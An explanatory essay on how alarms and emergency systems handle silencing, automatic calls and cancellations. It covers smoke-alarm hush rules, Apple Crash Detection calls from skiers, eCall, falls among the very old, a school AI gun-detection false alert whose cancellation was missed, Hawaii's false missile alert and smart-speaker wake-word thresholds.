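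Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2022) shows that when several alarms are linked, a person must be able to silence the alarm by pressing the button on the unit that detected the smoke. Someone in a bedroom may quieten units that are only repeating the signal, provided the original one keeps sounding. To stop the original by hand, they have to walk to it, and they will probably see on the way whether anything is burning. This is a simple check on a command to quieten an alarm, although it can also draw people towards a fire. If the original unit sounds again, all the others must restart.

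None of these rules requires the alarm to check who the person is. UL 985, the standard for household fire alarm control panels, is stricter. Intertek lists a key, a locked enclosure or a security code with at least 1,000 combinations as the permitted ways to restrict silencing under that standard. UL 217 relies on the person's location instead. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026), on the January 2026 revision, lists no change to the silencing rules.

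### Silencing from a phone

UL 217 allows manufacturers to let users silence an alarm from a phone or another remote device. The app must have the user confirm that they are near the alarm and have checked for smoke or fire. The standard's radio tests only loosely ensure that the user is nearby, since one of the options permits a range of up to 300 metres in the open. A manufacturer that did only the minimum would be relying mainly on the user's confirmation.

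Google, which now supports the Nest Protect, does more to prevent mistaken silencing. According to Google's *Silence Nest Protect*, users can silence only the second-generation model by app. The phone must have Bluetooth on and be within a few feet of the unit that first sounded. The user taps a yellow button, which turns red if they are too far away or the smoke is too thick, and then holds another button for about two seconds. Having to hold the button makes an accidental command unlikely, and having to go to the room makes a careless one less likely.

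| Sound from the Nest Protect | Can the user silence it? |
| --- | --- |
| Early warning of smoke or carbon monoxide | Yes |
| Smoke emergency | Yes, unless the smoke is too thick |
| Carbon monoxide emergency | Yes, below a legal limit; the app works three times, then only the button |
| False alarm from dust, steam or a malfunction | Not until someone fixes the cause |
| Low-battery chirp | No; the batteries need replacing |

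The carbon monoxide rule is sensible, because nobody can see or smell the gas, so people can't rule it out by looking round the room. After three corrections by phone, the app stops accepting more while the gas stays at emergency levels. The rule about dust and steam is harder to like, because it stops people from hushing the alarm when they may be right that there is no fire.

The Nest Protect is no longer on sale, and Google refers American customers to First Alert's SC5. That alarm sends alerts to phones, but First Alert's *SC5 Wired Smart Smoke & Carbon Monoxide Alarm* (2024) instructs users to silence it by pressing a button on its cover. This quietens smoke alarms for up to ten minutes and carbon monoxide alarms for up to six. A recorded voice then announces "Horn silenced, detector active", which warns everyone in earshot that the danger may not be over. A manual for First Alert's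 Onelink alarm, hosted by Manuals.online, instructs users to silence it with either the button or an app.

Google's instructions include no spoken command, and the SC5's mention only the button. An alarm would have to pick out speech over its own horn, and smart speakers already act on words that nobody addressed to them.

Manufacturers are still looking for easier ways to silence alarms. *Systems and Methods for Local Control of Emergency Notification Devices* (Vandenbussche, Read and colleagues, 2026), a patent application from First Alert's manufacturer Resideo, describes silencing an alarm from another device, such as a thermostat. The system would check that both devices are on the same local network and infer from this that the user is at the alarm. This inference is weak because a wall thermostat is always on the home network, and a person standing at it may be two floors away from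 the smoke. Short-range Bluetooth would be better evidence than whole-house Wi-Fi, but the application allows either.

### The alarm with no battery

The best argument for making alarms easy to silence is that people may otherwise leave them disabled. A reader commenting on the MacRumors report complained that alarms had gone off for no reason next to a seven-month-old baby, and that stopping them had taken a ladder in each room and a screwdriver to get the batteries out. People who have done that once may not put the batteries back. A hushed alarm, unlike one without batteries, still responds to slightly thicker smoke and returns to normal within minutes.

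In 46% of home fires where a smoke alarm was present but did not operate, its batteries were missing or disconnected, according to National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) data cited in UL's *Smoke Alarm Messages for Fire Safety Professionals* (2024). The same document lists cooking as the main cause of the false alarms that lead people to disable the device. In a First Alert survey (2024), 41% of respondents had disconnected a smoke alarm after a false alarm and 35% had removed its batteries, though the company used these figures to promote products designed to produce fewer false alarms.

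Tests in people's homes are better evidence than a manufacturer's poll. CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) covered 1,060 American households between 2019 and 2024, and field staff tested the alarms in 985 of them. About 99% of households had a smoke alarm, but 16% had no working alarm of any kind. A third of those with smoke alarms never tested them. Among households that expected all their alarms to work, 16% had at least one with a fault.

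Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024) gives the NFPA's estimate that working alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%. Some of that difference may reflect the kind of household that maintains its alarms. Recent state figures show how often fatal fires happen without a working one:

- In New Hampshire, fires killed 18 people in 2025. Of the 14 homes where they died, four definitely had working alarms, six had none and the rest were unclear, as NHPR (2026) reported.
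- In Arkansas, 14% of the homes in fatal fires in 2025 had working alarms, according to the Arkansas Department of Public Safety (2026).

Annoying alarms do not explain most of these deaths. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) found that 40% of home fire deaths from 2012 to 2016 occurred where there was no alarm and 17% where an alarm failed to operate. If missing or disconnected batteries explained 46% of the failures in fatal fires too, they would account for about 8% of deaths. This estimate is rough because it combines different years and applies a share from all fires to fatal ones. It could be too low because some homes without an alarm may once have had one that somebody tore down, or too high because batteries also go missing for reasons other than annoyance.

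Still, the figures support a hush that is easy to use deliberately but hard to trigger by accident. Making it slower or more awkward would prevent some careless commands, but it would also lead more people to remove the battery, which stops the alarm from sounding even when smoke exceeds the limit.

Fewer false alarms would help more than any improvement to the button. *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements* (Heizman and Michael) describes a test in which alarms must tolerate cooking smoke. In the ninth edition of the standard, a flaming polyurethane foam fire follows immediately, and the alarm must detect it. Manufacturers had until 30 June 2024 to meet the eighth or ninth edition. Fire and building codes do not require owners to replace older alarms straight away, so one made to the previous rules in early 2024 can stay above the cooker until 2034.

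## Crash detection on phones: silence taken as a yes

iPhones and Apple Watches use a feature called Crash Detection to call the emergency services after a severe car crash. The device shows an alert, waits, and places the call if the user does nothing. A burglar alarm makes the same assumption when its 30-second abort window closes, but it alerts a monitoring centre first. The phone calls the public emergency number directly.

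### From impact to emergency call

Apple launched the feature in September 2022 on the iPhone 14 and that year's watches, and it is on by default. According to The Colorado Sun, an accelerometer and a gyroscope measure abrupt changes in speed and rotation, GPS tracks the device's speed, a barometer measures air pressure, and a microphone picks up loud noise. The software looks for a combination of signals typical of a crash bad enough to break bones. Apple trained it on more than a million hours of driving and crash data, according to MacRumors.

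According to Apple's current support page, a device that detects a crash sounds an alarm and displays an alert for ten seconds. The user can slide a control to call at once, or dismiss the alert. If they do neither, a 30-second countdown begins, with loud whoops, strong vibration and, on an iPhone, flashing lights. When it ends, the device calls the emergency services and messages the user's emergency contacts. The user therefore has about 40 seconds to stop the call.

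The phone plays a recorded message to the operator and through its own speaker. The message includes the estimated coordinates and repeats every five seconds, more quietly after the first time so that anyone nearby can talk over it. In the 2022 version, it began "the owner of this iPhone was in a severe car crash" and added that the owner was not responding. The phone had detected the lack of response but had only inferred the crash. The operator heard both stated as facts, with no indication of the software's confidence level.

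Dismissing the alert before the call begins is an abort. After that, the user can only cancel, by telling the operator that nothing is wrong. MacRumors' *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (April 2023) reported that Apple asks people to stay on the line and explain. Apple's guide to watchOS 10, the watch software released that autumn, still told anyone who had started an emergency call by accident to tap "End Call". Hanging up is a poor way to cancel, because the operator can't tell whether the caller is fine, has fainted or has lost the signal.

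Reports from 2022 and 2023 describe a shorter wait, with a ten-second alert followed by a ten-second countdown. The watchOS 10 guide also gives 20 seconds in total, but Apple's guide for watchOS 11, released in September 2024, gives ten seconds followed by 30. Apple's current support page gives the same times for iPhones. An AT&T help page still gave 20 seconds in June 2026, so some owners may think they have half as long as they do.

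### Skiers who missed the alert

In Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023), one official said that a phone may mistake a chairlift ride for a drive and the skier's abrupt stop at the bottom of the run for a crash. Skiers could therefore trigger a call without falling.

Emergency call centres near American ski resorts received such calls throughout the winter of 2022 to 2023. Besides The Colorado Sun and MacRumors, Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* and KPCW (2022), a Utah radio station, reported local figures:

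| Place | Automated calls from Apple devices | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summit County, Colorado | 71 in one December weekend | The Colorado Sun |
| Summit County, Colorado | 185 from 13 to 22 January | MacRumors |
| Grand County, Colorado | 20 to 30 a day | The Colorado Sun |
| Vail, Colorado | About 20 a day | The Colorado Sun |
| Pitkin County, Colorado | 15 to 20 a day | The Colorado Sun |
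| Cook County, Minnesota | 155 in part of the winter, from 1 December | Fox Business |
| Summit County, Utah | 3 to 5 a day in November, 20 to 25 in busy periods | KPCW |

Some of these counts probably include hard falls detected by watches, an earlier, separate Apple feature. None of the 71 calls from the December weekend involved an emergency. But the same week, two phones called Vail's dispatchers at the same moment, and both owners had been in a real car crash.

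Most of the skiers did not know that their phones were calling anyone. Dave Rossi, communications director for Summit County, Colorado, told Fox Business that the phones were in ski trousers and puffy coats. Owners apologised and explained that they were skiing when dispatchers reached them, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*.

Often nobody picked up. In Summit County, a sheriff's deputy then had to ask the ski patrol to check the coordinates. Pitkin County usually had only one or two operators taking calls, who sometimes put a caller with an existing emergency on hold to answer an automated call from a phone in somebody's pocket. The only dispatcher on duty in Cook County was also responsible for inmates at the local jail. The sheriff there estimated that the 155 calls had taken nearly 30 hours of staff time, or about 12 minutes each.

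Grand County coped better. The sheriff found the calls time-consuming but said they had not affected operations. Dispatchers could often tell that a call was false, and they didn't ring back unless something else suggested trouble. This saved work, but it meant they had begun to treat silence from a ski slope as a sign that nothing was wrong, the opposite of the phone's default. In Summit County, Trina Dummer, who ran the call centre, warned that so many calls could desensitise dispatchers and divert resources from real emergencies.

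Apple sent four employees to watch Dummer's team for a day. It also adjusted the software three times between November 2022 and March 2023. The first update followed reports that roller coasters were setting the feature off, according to BGR's *Apple Releases iOS 16.1.2 With Crash Detection Optimization*. Apple did not explain what it had changed. Summit County's sheriff said in December that an update Apple had told him about had not changed his numbers.

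It is hard to tell whether the later updates or the longer countdown worked, because ski counties do not seem to have published comparable counts for 2025 or 2026. Some call centres could not produce them. The centre serving Durango, Colorado, for example, did not record what kind of device each call came from, The Durango Herald reports, although its director suspected Apple's devices when misdials rose by 25% in a month. An undated notice from Livermore Fire District, *Apple's Crash Detection*, describes a "noticeable uptick" in automated calls in another part of Colorado but gives no figures.

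### When silence is evidence

The default exists because an unconscious driver can't confirm that they need help. A phone that waited for a yes would fail the people who needed it most, especially on roads where nobody else would see the wreck. The RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) describes a March 2023 crash in Cardiff in which a car left the road and hit trees. Three occupants died, two were seriously injured, and nobody found them for 46 hours.

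At Cook County's 12 minutes each, a thousand false calls would take about 200 hours of staff time. Most people would accept that to save one life in a case like that, and Apple said in early 2023 that the feature had already helped to save several. But dispatchers were most worried that a false call would delay help for someone else.

The default also depends on an assumption about people who are fine, namely that they will notice the alert and dismiss it. The odds calculation that applied to waving at a smoke alarm applies here too:

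odds of a crash after no answer = odds before × P(no answer, given a crash) / P(no answer, given no crash)

Suppose that 60% of people in severe crashes don't answer. If only 5% of unhurt drivers miss the alert, because the phone is in a holder on the dashboard, silence multiplies the odds of a real crash by 12. But silence doesn't change the odds for skiers, which are very low to begin with, if 60% of unhurt skiers also miss the alert. The countdown then prevents some false calls, but the remaining calls are no more likely to be real than they would be without it.

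A longer countdown helps only people who would notice the alarm between the old deadline and the new one. Some skiers will, but those with a phone under several layers of clothing may not notice it until they reach the next lift. The longer countdown also makes everyone in a real crash who can't respond wait about 20 seconds longer for help. That is short compared with the time an ambulance takes to arrive, so the change was probably worth making.

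Rossi suggested using more evidence than silence. He hoped a future update would cancel the call if the phone kept moving after the impact, since the skier would presumably have got up. That would work well for someone who skis on down the mountain, but it would be riskier after a car crash, where an injured passenger may thrash about or someone else may pick up the phone.

### Five presses in a pocket

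On many Android phones, pressing the power button five times starts a call to the emergency services. This is a raising command, so the phone does not have to detect anything. Android Police, a technology news site, reports that Google made such a feature compulsory with Android 12, released in 2021. People soon began to trigger it by accident, and many never realised it.

On Sunday 18 June 2023, police in Devon and Cornwall received 169 silent calls, in which the operator can't hear anyone on the line, in 19 hours. That is about one every seven minutes. Devon and Cornwall Police's *Silent 999 calls* reports that such calls had risen by 25% in recent weeks and links the increase to an Android update issued between October 2022 and February 2023. Staff spend time ringing back after silent calls. A silent call can take an operator up to 20 minutes, according to 9to5Google, which cites the BBC's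 reporting from Scotland.

In *Android smartphone update results in record volume of 999 calls*, Jacques (2023) reported that the National Police Chiefs' Council believed the update was having "a significant impact" on record call volumes across the UK. The council acknowledged other causes, and the count from Devon and Cornwall covers silent calls from every kind of phone. The figures therefore support the complaint but do not show how many calls Android caused.

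Requiring five presses is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because whatever presses the button once in a pocket can press it again. The burglar alarm standard avoids this by requiring two separate actions for a panic alarm. But even a two-button trigger can misfire if people use the buttons for something else. Older iPhones could place an emergency call when someone held down the side button and a volume button. The Colorado Sun reports that this feature caused an earlier wave of calls from skiers, who were probably trying to adjust the speakers in their helmets.

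### Cars that call before anyone answers

The European in-car system eCall connects to an operator without first checking whether anyone in the car responds. The operator asks whether they need help, so if nobody answers, a trained person decides what the silence means and can listen for sounds inside the car. An iPhone calls when a timer runs out without a response, so silence has already counted as a yes by the time an operator picks up.

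The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) opposes making emergency services wait for confirmation. Its *10 years of eCall in the EU* (2025) argues that responding only to verified accidents defeats one of eCall's main purposes, which is getting help to people who can't speak.

But the pressure to verify is understandable. In 15 countries that supplied figures to EENA for 2024, only 53,682 (15%) of the 356,746 eCalls that call centres received concerned real emergencies. The share was 100% in Malta, which had 18 eCalls, and 1.7% in Portugal, which had 15,626, so the countries may be counting differently.

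Most eCalls come from someone pressing the button:

- In the Basque Country, 3,381 of the 3,741 eCalls in 2025 were manual, or 90%, according to SOS Deiak's *eCALL ESTADISTIKA 2025*, the regional emergency centre's official count.
- In France, 83% of about 12,000 eCalls in 2019 were manual. After filtering, operators passed on only 3% of all eCalls as real emergencies, according to CEPT, an association of European postal and telecoms authorities.
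- In Finland, 94% of manual eCalls have been false, compared with about 80% of all eCalls, according to the country's transport agency, Traficom.

The automatic calls are much more reliable, as the UK's figures also show, so an operator who hears nothing after an automatic eCall has better reason to send help than one who hears nothing from a phone on a ski slope. People are also easier to reach in a car, because the operator's voice comes out of a speaker in the cabin.

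Even so, eCall has saved few lives so far in Finland, the country that has studied it most closely. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026) estimated its effects there from emergency call records, accident statistics and other data. Traficom, which commissioned the study, reports that eCall prevented an estimated one death or so between 2019 and 2023, though the researchers could not identify any accident in which it had saved someone. Only about one in eight Finnish cars and vans has the system. The researchers expect it to save about one life a year as it spreads.

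### People who fall and do not call

A study of falls among very old people gives a strong reason to doubt that people in trouble will ask for help, so the many false calls don't by themselves justify leaving it to people to ask. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people aged over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for one year or until they died. Some lived in their own homes, and others in sheltered housing or care homes. The participants or their carers reported falls by phone or in weekly postal reports, and a nurse visited or rang to find out what had happened.

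Sixty-six people fell a total of 265 times. In 143 of those falls, the person was alone and could not get up without help. The person had a call alarm, such as a pendant or a bell in the room, in 141 of these 143 falls, but did not use it in 113 of the 141 (80%).

In 38 of these falls, a person who had an alarm was on the floor for more than an hour, and in 37 of the 38 they had not used it. About a third of the falls without a call led to more than an hour on the floor, compared with one or perhaps two of the 28 falls in which people did call.

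The participants gave many reasons. Some had left the pendant on a chair or a bedside table. One man's pendant failed because of a power cut the day before, and a woman who fell on the pavement assumed that hers wouldn't work outdoors. Others wanted to get up by themselves. One confused woman wrongly thought she had set off her alarm.

The comparison between callers and non-callers probably exaggerates how much pressing the button would have helped, because people who managed to press it were likely to be more alert. Severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of spending over an hour on the floor about eightfold, but this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 20 such people (95% confidence interval 2 to 31). Not every unused alarm led to harm. In care homes, where people used their alarms least, staff usually found fallen residents within the hour.

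The participants were also much older and frailer than most drivers, and the study took place in the early 2000s, so the 80% figure should not be applied to car crashes. But the results show that conscious people can need help for an hour or more without asking for it, even when they own a device for doing so, and a system that relies on raising commands will miss them.

Fleming and Brayne suggest that automatic fall detectors could help those least able to call. According to Apple, the detector in its watch calls automatically only if it senses a hard fall and the wearer then stays still for about a minute, so silence alone is not enough. This is close to what Rossi wanted for skiers, and it should prevent many false calls for people who have got up again.

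It would also have missed some of the people in Cambridge. One woman was wearing her alarm but did not press it because she was afraid of ending up in hospital. She spent a quarter of an hour shuffling from the bathroom to an armchair, and a watch would probably not have called anyone, which is what she wanted. A care home resident who had fallen beside her bed did want help. She took over an hour to crawl round the bed to the call bell, and because she kept moving, a watch might not have called for her either.

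## A school gun alert: a cancellation that did not reach everyone

On 20 October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Staff cancelled the alert within two minutes, but armed police arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed him. The student didn't know about the alert until officers were pointing guns at him. A skier whose phone wrongly reports a crash can tell the operator that nothing is wrong, but the student depended on other people to correct the alert and pass the correction on.

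The school's existing security cameras feed Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert. The software searches the footage for objects that look like firearms and estimates the likelihood of a threat (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, Omnilert staff review the images and decide whether to forward the alert to the school. Baltimore County introduced the system in 2023 and had it in all its schools by spring 2024. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's three-year contract costs $2.6 million.

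### From alert to handcuffs

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the cancellation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert | – |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it | 0 |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | 11 |
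| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon | 17 |

Nobody took any further action in the Omnilert system after the cancellation. Everything that brought the police to the school happened outside it.

Taki Allen, 16, had been eating the crisps while he waited with friends for a ride home after football practice. Early reports focused on him, but four teenagers sued in November 2026. Their complaint alleges that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Body camera footage shows officers approaching with their guns drawn, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). The officers found no firearm.

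### Why the principal missed the cancellation

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Under the district's procedure, trained staff in its central safety office either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals receive alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". It is a lot to expect a principal who has a police officer's number not to call it after receiving a picture of a possible gunman outside the school.

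Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints, and The Baltimore Banner gives the fullest account of its findings. The alert reached the principal as a text message with a link to a video. She opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could miss the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text. The principal said she noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who told her they had cleared the school grounds.

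She looked closely at the evidence before calling anyone, as a careful person would, but doing so kept her from seeing the correction. The alert was also 13 minutes old by the time she reported it. Even a correct alert that old would have been poor evidence of where a gunman was.

Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was notified when the safety staff cancelled it. If so, the cancellation had probably been on the principal's phone for about 11 minutes when she contacted the resource officer. A delivery record can show that a message reached a phone, but not that its owner read it.

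People later in the chain may have had no cancellation to read. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, the complaint describes the principal's report as a screenshot of the original alert. A screenshot shows the alert's status at the time it was taken, so a later cancellation can't change it. The resource officer then called the precinct, and a spoken report has no link to the Omnilert system.

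The alert also gained credibility as people passed it on. It began as a software guess that three reviewers rejected. By the time it reached the officers, it was a school principal's report of a suspicious person with a weapon, relayed by a fellow officer. Even police forces that ignore burglar sensors respond to eyewitnesses. The principal was looking at the same images as the reviewers and was not an eyewitness, but the officers could not have known this from the wording of the report.

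### How rarely an alert needed police

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts Omnilert forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At those rates, out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

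In their complaint, the students treat the second figure as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this goes too far, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the alert that evening, which gave a 90% probability of a gun, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). Unless such high values were very rare, or most of the objects were convincing replicas, a forwarded alert marked 90% had a much lower than 90% chance of involving a real gun. A principal who believed that number would have had good reason to call the police.

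She would also have had little practice with these alerts. The Banner reports thousands of them since 2023. If there were 3,000 in two years, the central safety office would have handled about four a day. Each principal would have seen about nine a year if the alerts were spread evenly over 165 schools, which is too few for most people to learn from experience how often the software is wrong.

Training did not make up for this. The school system told investigators that administrators and principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify the claim. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

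### Did the system work as designed?

Three days after the incident, Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. She rejected a comprehensive evaluation and suggested that she and her staff already reviewed the system regularly. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed.

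This is a fair description of the first two minutes. Software that has to catch real guns will flag some harmless objects, and the reviewers, whose job was to reject them, did so quickly. But the design also included the district's choices to send unreviewed alerts to people with no role in reviewing them and to use a format that made the cancellation easy to miss.

The two sides also disagree about how understandable the original error was. A company spokesperson said that the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Allen, who was shown the image by police, told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general attributed the alert mainly to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which was near his hip or pocket and held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing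 its privacy policy.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether race had played a part. The inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes moving objects and does not use a person's race or gender. But software that doesn't use race as an input could still make more errors for people with darker skin, for example if it had more trouble separating a dark hand from a dark object. A single incident can't show whether this happens; that would require comparing false alerts across large numbers of students.

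Davis was not persuaded. He also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. A finding about the software can't resolve that question, because the principal made her decision after the software and the reviewers had finished.

### What has changed since

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, hold training twice a year for executive staff and police, and have everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that alerts look the same to everyone. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and reminded resource officers of the procedure for reports after school hours.

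Most of these measures depend on people remembering the right procedure while they are frightened. Switching to the app could help more, but only if the app still shows the cancellation when someone enlarges the picture.

Parker and Pryce reported in The Baltimore Sun that a councilman in neighbouring Baltimore City, whose schools use a different company's gun detection system, proposed oversight hearings. Julian Jones, a county councilman, had called for a review of Omnilert and later commended the district and the police for their response. He said they had shown him cases in which the system helped prevent bad outcomes, but his statement didn't describe any.

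The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026 against Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert apologized, saying that what happened to the four "should not have happened", but defended its practice of sending anything that could be a firearm to trained people for review. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported that the district still had confidence in the technology. No court has ruled on the allegations.

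### Hawaii's 38 minutes

The reviewers at Kenwood cancelled the alert quickly, but the cancellation did not reach everyone. In Hawaii in January 2018, by contrast, the authorities took 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received a false alarm.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned the whole state by phone and broadcast that a ballistic missile was on its way. The message told people to take shelter immediately and added "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The employee who sent it during a drill thought the emergency was real, while his colleagues understood that it was an exercise, according to AP's (2018) report on the final investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The agency did not require a second warning officer to confirm a missile alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile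 alert cites human error*.

The agency cancelled the alert in its own system about five minutes later. This stopped further transmissions but did not send an all-clear to anyone who had already received the warning. According to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the first authoritative public correction came at 8:20, on social media. The emergency alert system sent its correction at 8:45.

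For 25 minutes, people relied largely on the news, social media, or someone who had seen either to learn that there was no danger. Those who had followed the instruction and were sheltering with only the original message on their phones were among the least likely to find out.

The delay happened mainly because nobody had prepared for a false alarm. Next TV's *FCC*, an article on the commission's preliminary findings, reports that the state had no plan for correcting one. Staff had a ready-made message for announcing a missile, but they had to work out how to withdraw it and write the correction while the public waited. NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert* reports that Hawaii's own investigation also blamed weak management controls, poorly designed software and human factors.

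Afterwards, the agency began requiring two officers to approve every alert, which makes false alarms less likely. It also prepared a correction message in advance so that it could correct the next false alarm sooner. The FCC made about a dozen recommendations for the whole country, including that drills stop using the phrase "this is not a drill". A prepared message would have made little difference at Kenwood, where the cancellation went out promptly through the same system as the alert.

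### Following the alert to the last person

For a correction to work, it has to follow every path that the alert took, including paths that people created themselves. At Kenwood, each step needed a different remedy:

| Who acted on the alert | How it reached them | What could have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principal | Text message with a link to a video | The word "cancelled" across the picture |
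| School resource officer | Screenshot, according to the complaint | A live link that shows the current status |
| Local precinct | Call from the resource officer | A record of the cancellation in the police dispatch system |
| Officers sent to the school | Report of a suspicious person with a weapon | A dispatcher who checks the alert's status and tells them |

The first remedy, a simple one, is for the cancellation to change the alert itself, so that anyone who opens, replays or enlarges the picture sees the new status. A screenshot taken after that moment would also show the word "cancelled". If the cancellation arrives as a second message, people will usually pay more attention to the picture of a possible gun. Changing the alert would probably have been enough at Kenwood, provided that the video updated while it was already open.

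It would not help with a screenshot taken before the cancellation, so the police need their own way to check. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to verify an alert's status before they send officers. It also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. These proposals come from one side in a lawsuit, but they cover steps that the district's retraining relies on people to remember. The burglar alarm industry's grading standard already requires monitoring staff to contact the police when a customer cancels late. The first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which was ample time to look up a record.

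Acknowledgement matters because a cancellation has to succeed with every recipient, while a false alert needs only one person to act on it. Suppose that each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others. Then:

P(at least one person misses it) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 15 recipients, as at Kenwood, the chance that at least one misses the cancellation is 54%. With five, it is 23%. Most people who miss a cancellation will do nothing, so the chance of an armed response is far lower. The calculation still supports the inspector general's recommendation to review how many people get alerts.

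If the system also asked each person to confirm seeing the cancellation, it could try again with those who did not respond. A second attempt with the same 95% success rate would reduce the risk that at least one of 15 recipients misses the cancellation to about 4%. That assumes the two attempts fail independently, but someone studying an enlarged picture could miss both texts for the same reason. The second attempt should therefore use a different channel, such as a phone call.

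People who constantly receive requests for confirmation may learn to tap without reading them. Bruggeman (2022), in *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*, describes how frequent notifications had dulled staff responses to an emergency alert system at the Texas primary school where a gunman killed 21 people. Poor Wi-Fi also hampered the alerts. A system that tracked acknowledgements would at least have shown who had not responded.

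The district could reduce the problem by holding back the copies it sends for awareness until the reviewers have finished. At Kenwood, the wait would have been two minutes, and the principal would never have received an active alert. The reviewers could then have aborted the alert for most recipients instead of cancelling it. In a real attack, however, staff in the building, who can lock the doors, would hear two minutes later. A reasonable compromise would be to keep sending immediate alerts while pupils are in class and to delay the awareness copies in the evening, when there are fewer people to protect.

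Reviewers can also be wrong, and so can the software. A student wounded in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's handgun. A principal who sees a real gun in a cancelled alert must therefore be able to raise the alarm again. This is a reason to keep the picture, mark it as cancelled, and show who cancelled it and when.

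The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law would require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That is sensible if the reviewers answer, but the Kenwood principal said she had tried to contact safety staff. If nobody answers within a few seconds, she should be able to call the police directly, and the dispatcher should tell officers what she saw and that three people who reviewed the same image found no threat.

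## Smart speakers: misheard commands and the question of who is speaking

The reviewers at Kenwood High School corrected the software through a system built for that purpose, but someone correcting a smart speaker at home may have only their voice. Software then has to work out whether they were talking to the speaker, what they meant and whether they are allowed to give that order.

Amazon's assistant, Alexa, runs on its Echo speakers, and Gemini for Home is replacing the older Google Assistant on Google's. Suppose a resident shouts "Alexa, call for help" while a smoke alarm sounds in the hall. The command goes through five steps, and it can fail at any of them:

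| Step | What can go wrong | Rough time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wake word: the speaker listens for "Alexa" | It misses the word, or responds to a similar one | About a second to say |
| Speech recognition: software turns the sound into text | The siren covers part of the sentence | The length of the sentence, plus a pause to confirm that it is over |
| Interpretation: software works out what the text asks for | It answers a remark that needed action | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds |
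| Permission check | It refuses the right person or accepts the wrong one | Nothing for a call for help; several seconds for a spoken code |
| Action | Nothing happens, or the wrong thing does | Under a second for a lamp; longer for a person to answer a call |

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, reverse-engineered the software of a first-generation Echo to see how it detects the wake word. The speaker gave every sound a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.57, it turned on its light and began sending audio to Amazon's servers. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 was a "near miss", which produced no light and no upload. The servers then ran a more powerful check on the uploaded audio. If that check did not find the wake word, the light went off and the upload stopped within one or two seconds.

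The required score fell to 0.43 when the Echo was playing music or in a call, because its own sound made the wake word harder to pick out. A smoke alarm creates the same difficulty. Amazon says Echo speakers detect alarm sounds with the same technology as the wake word, so in principle a speaker that has just recognised a smoke alarm could lower its threshold for the next few minutes. It would respond to more stray speech, but somebody is also most likely to need it then.

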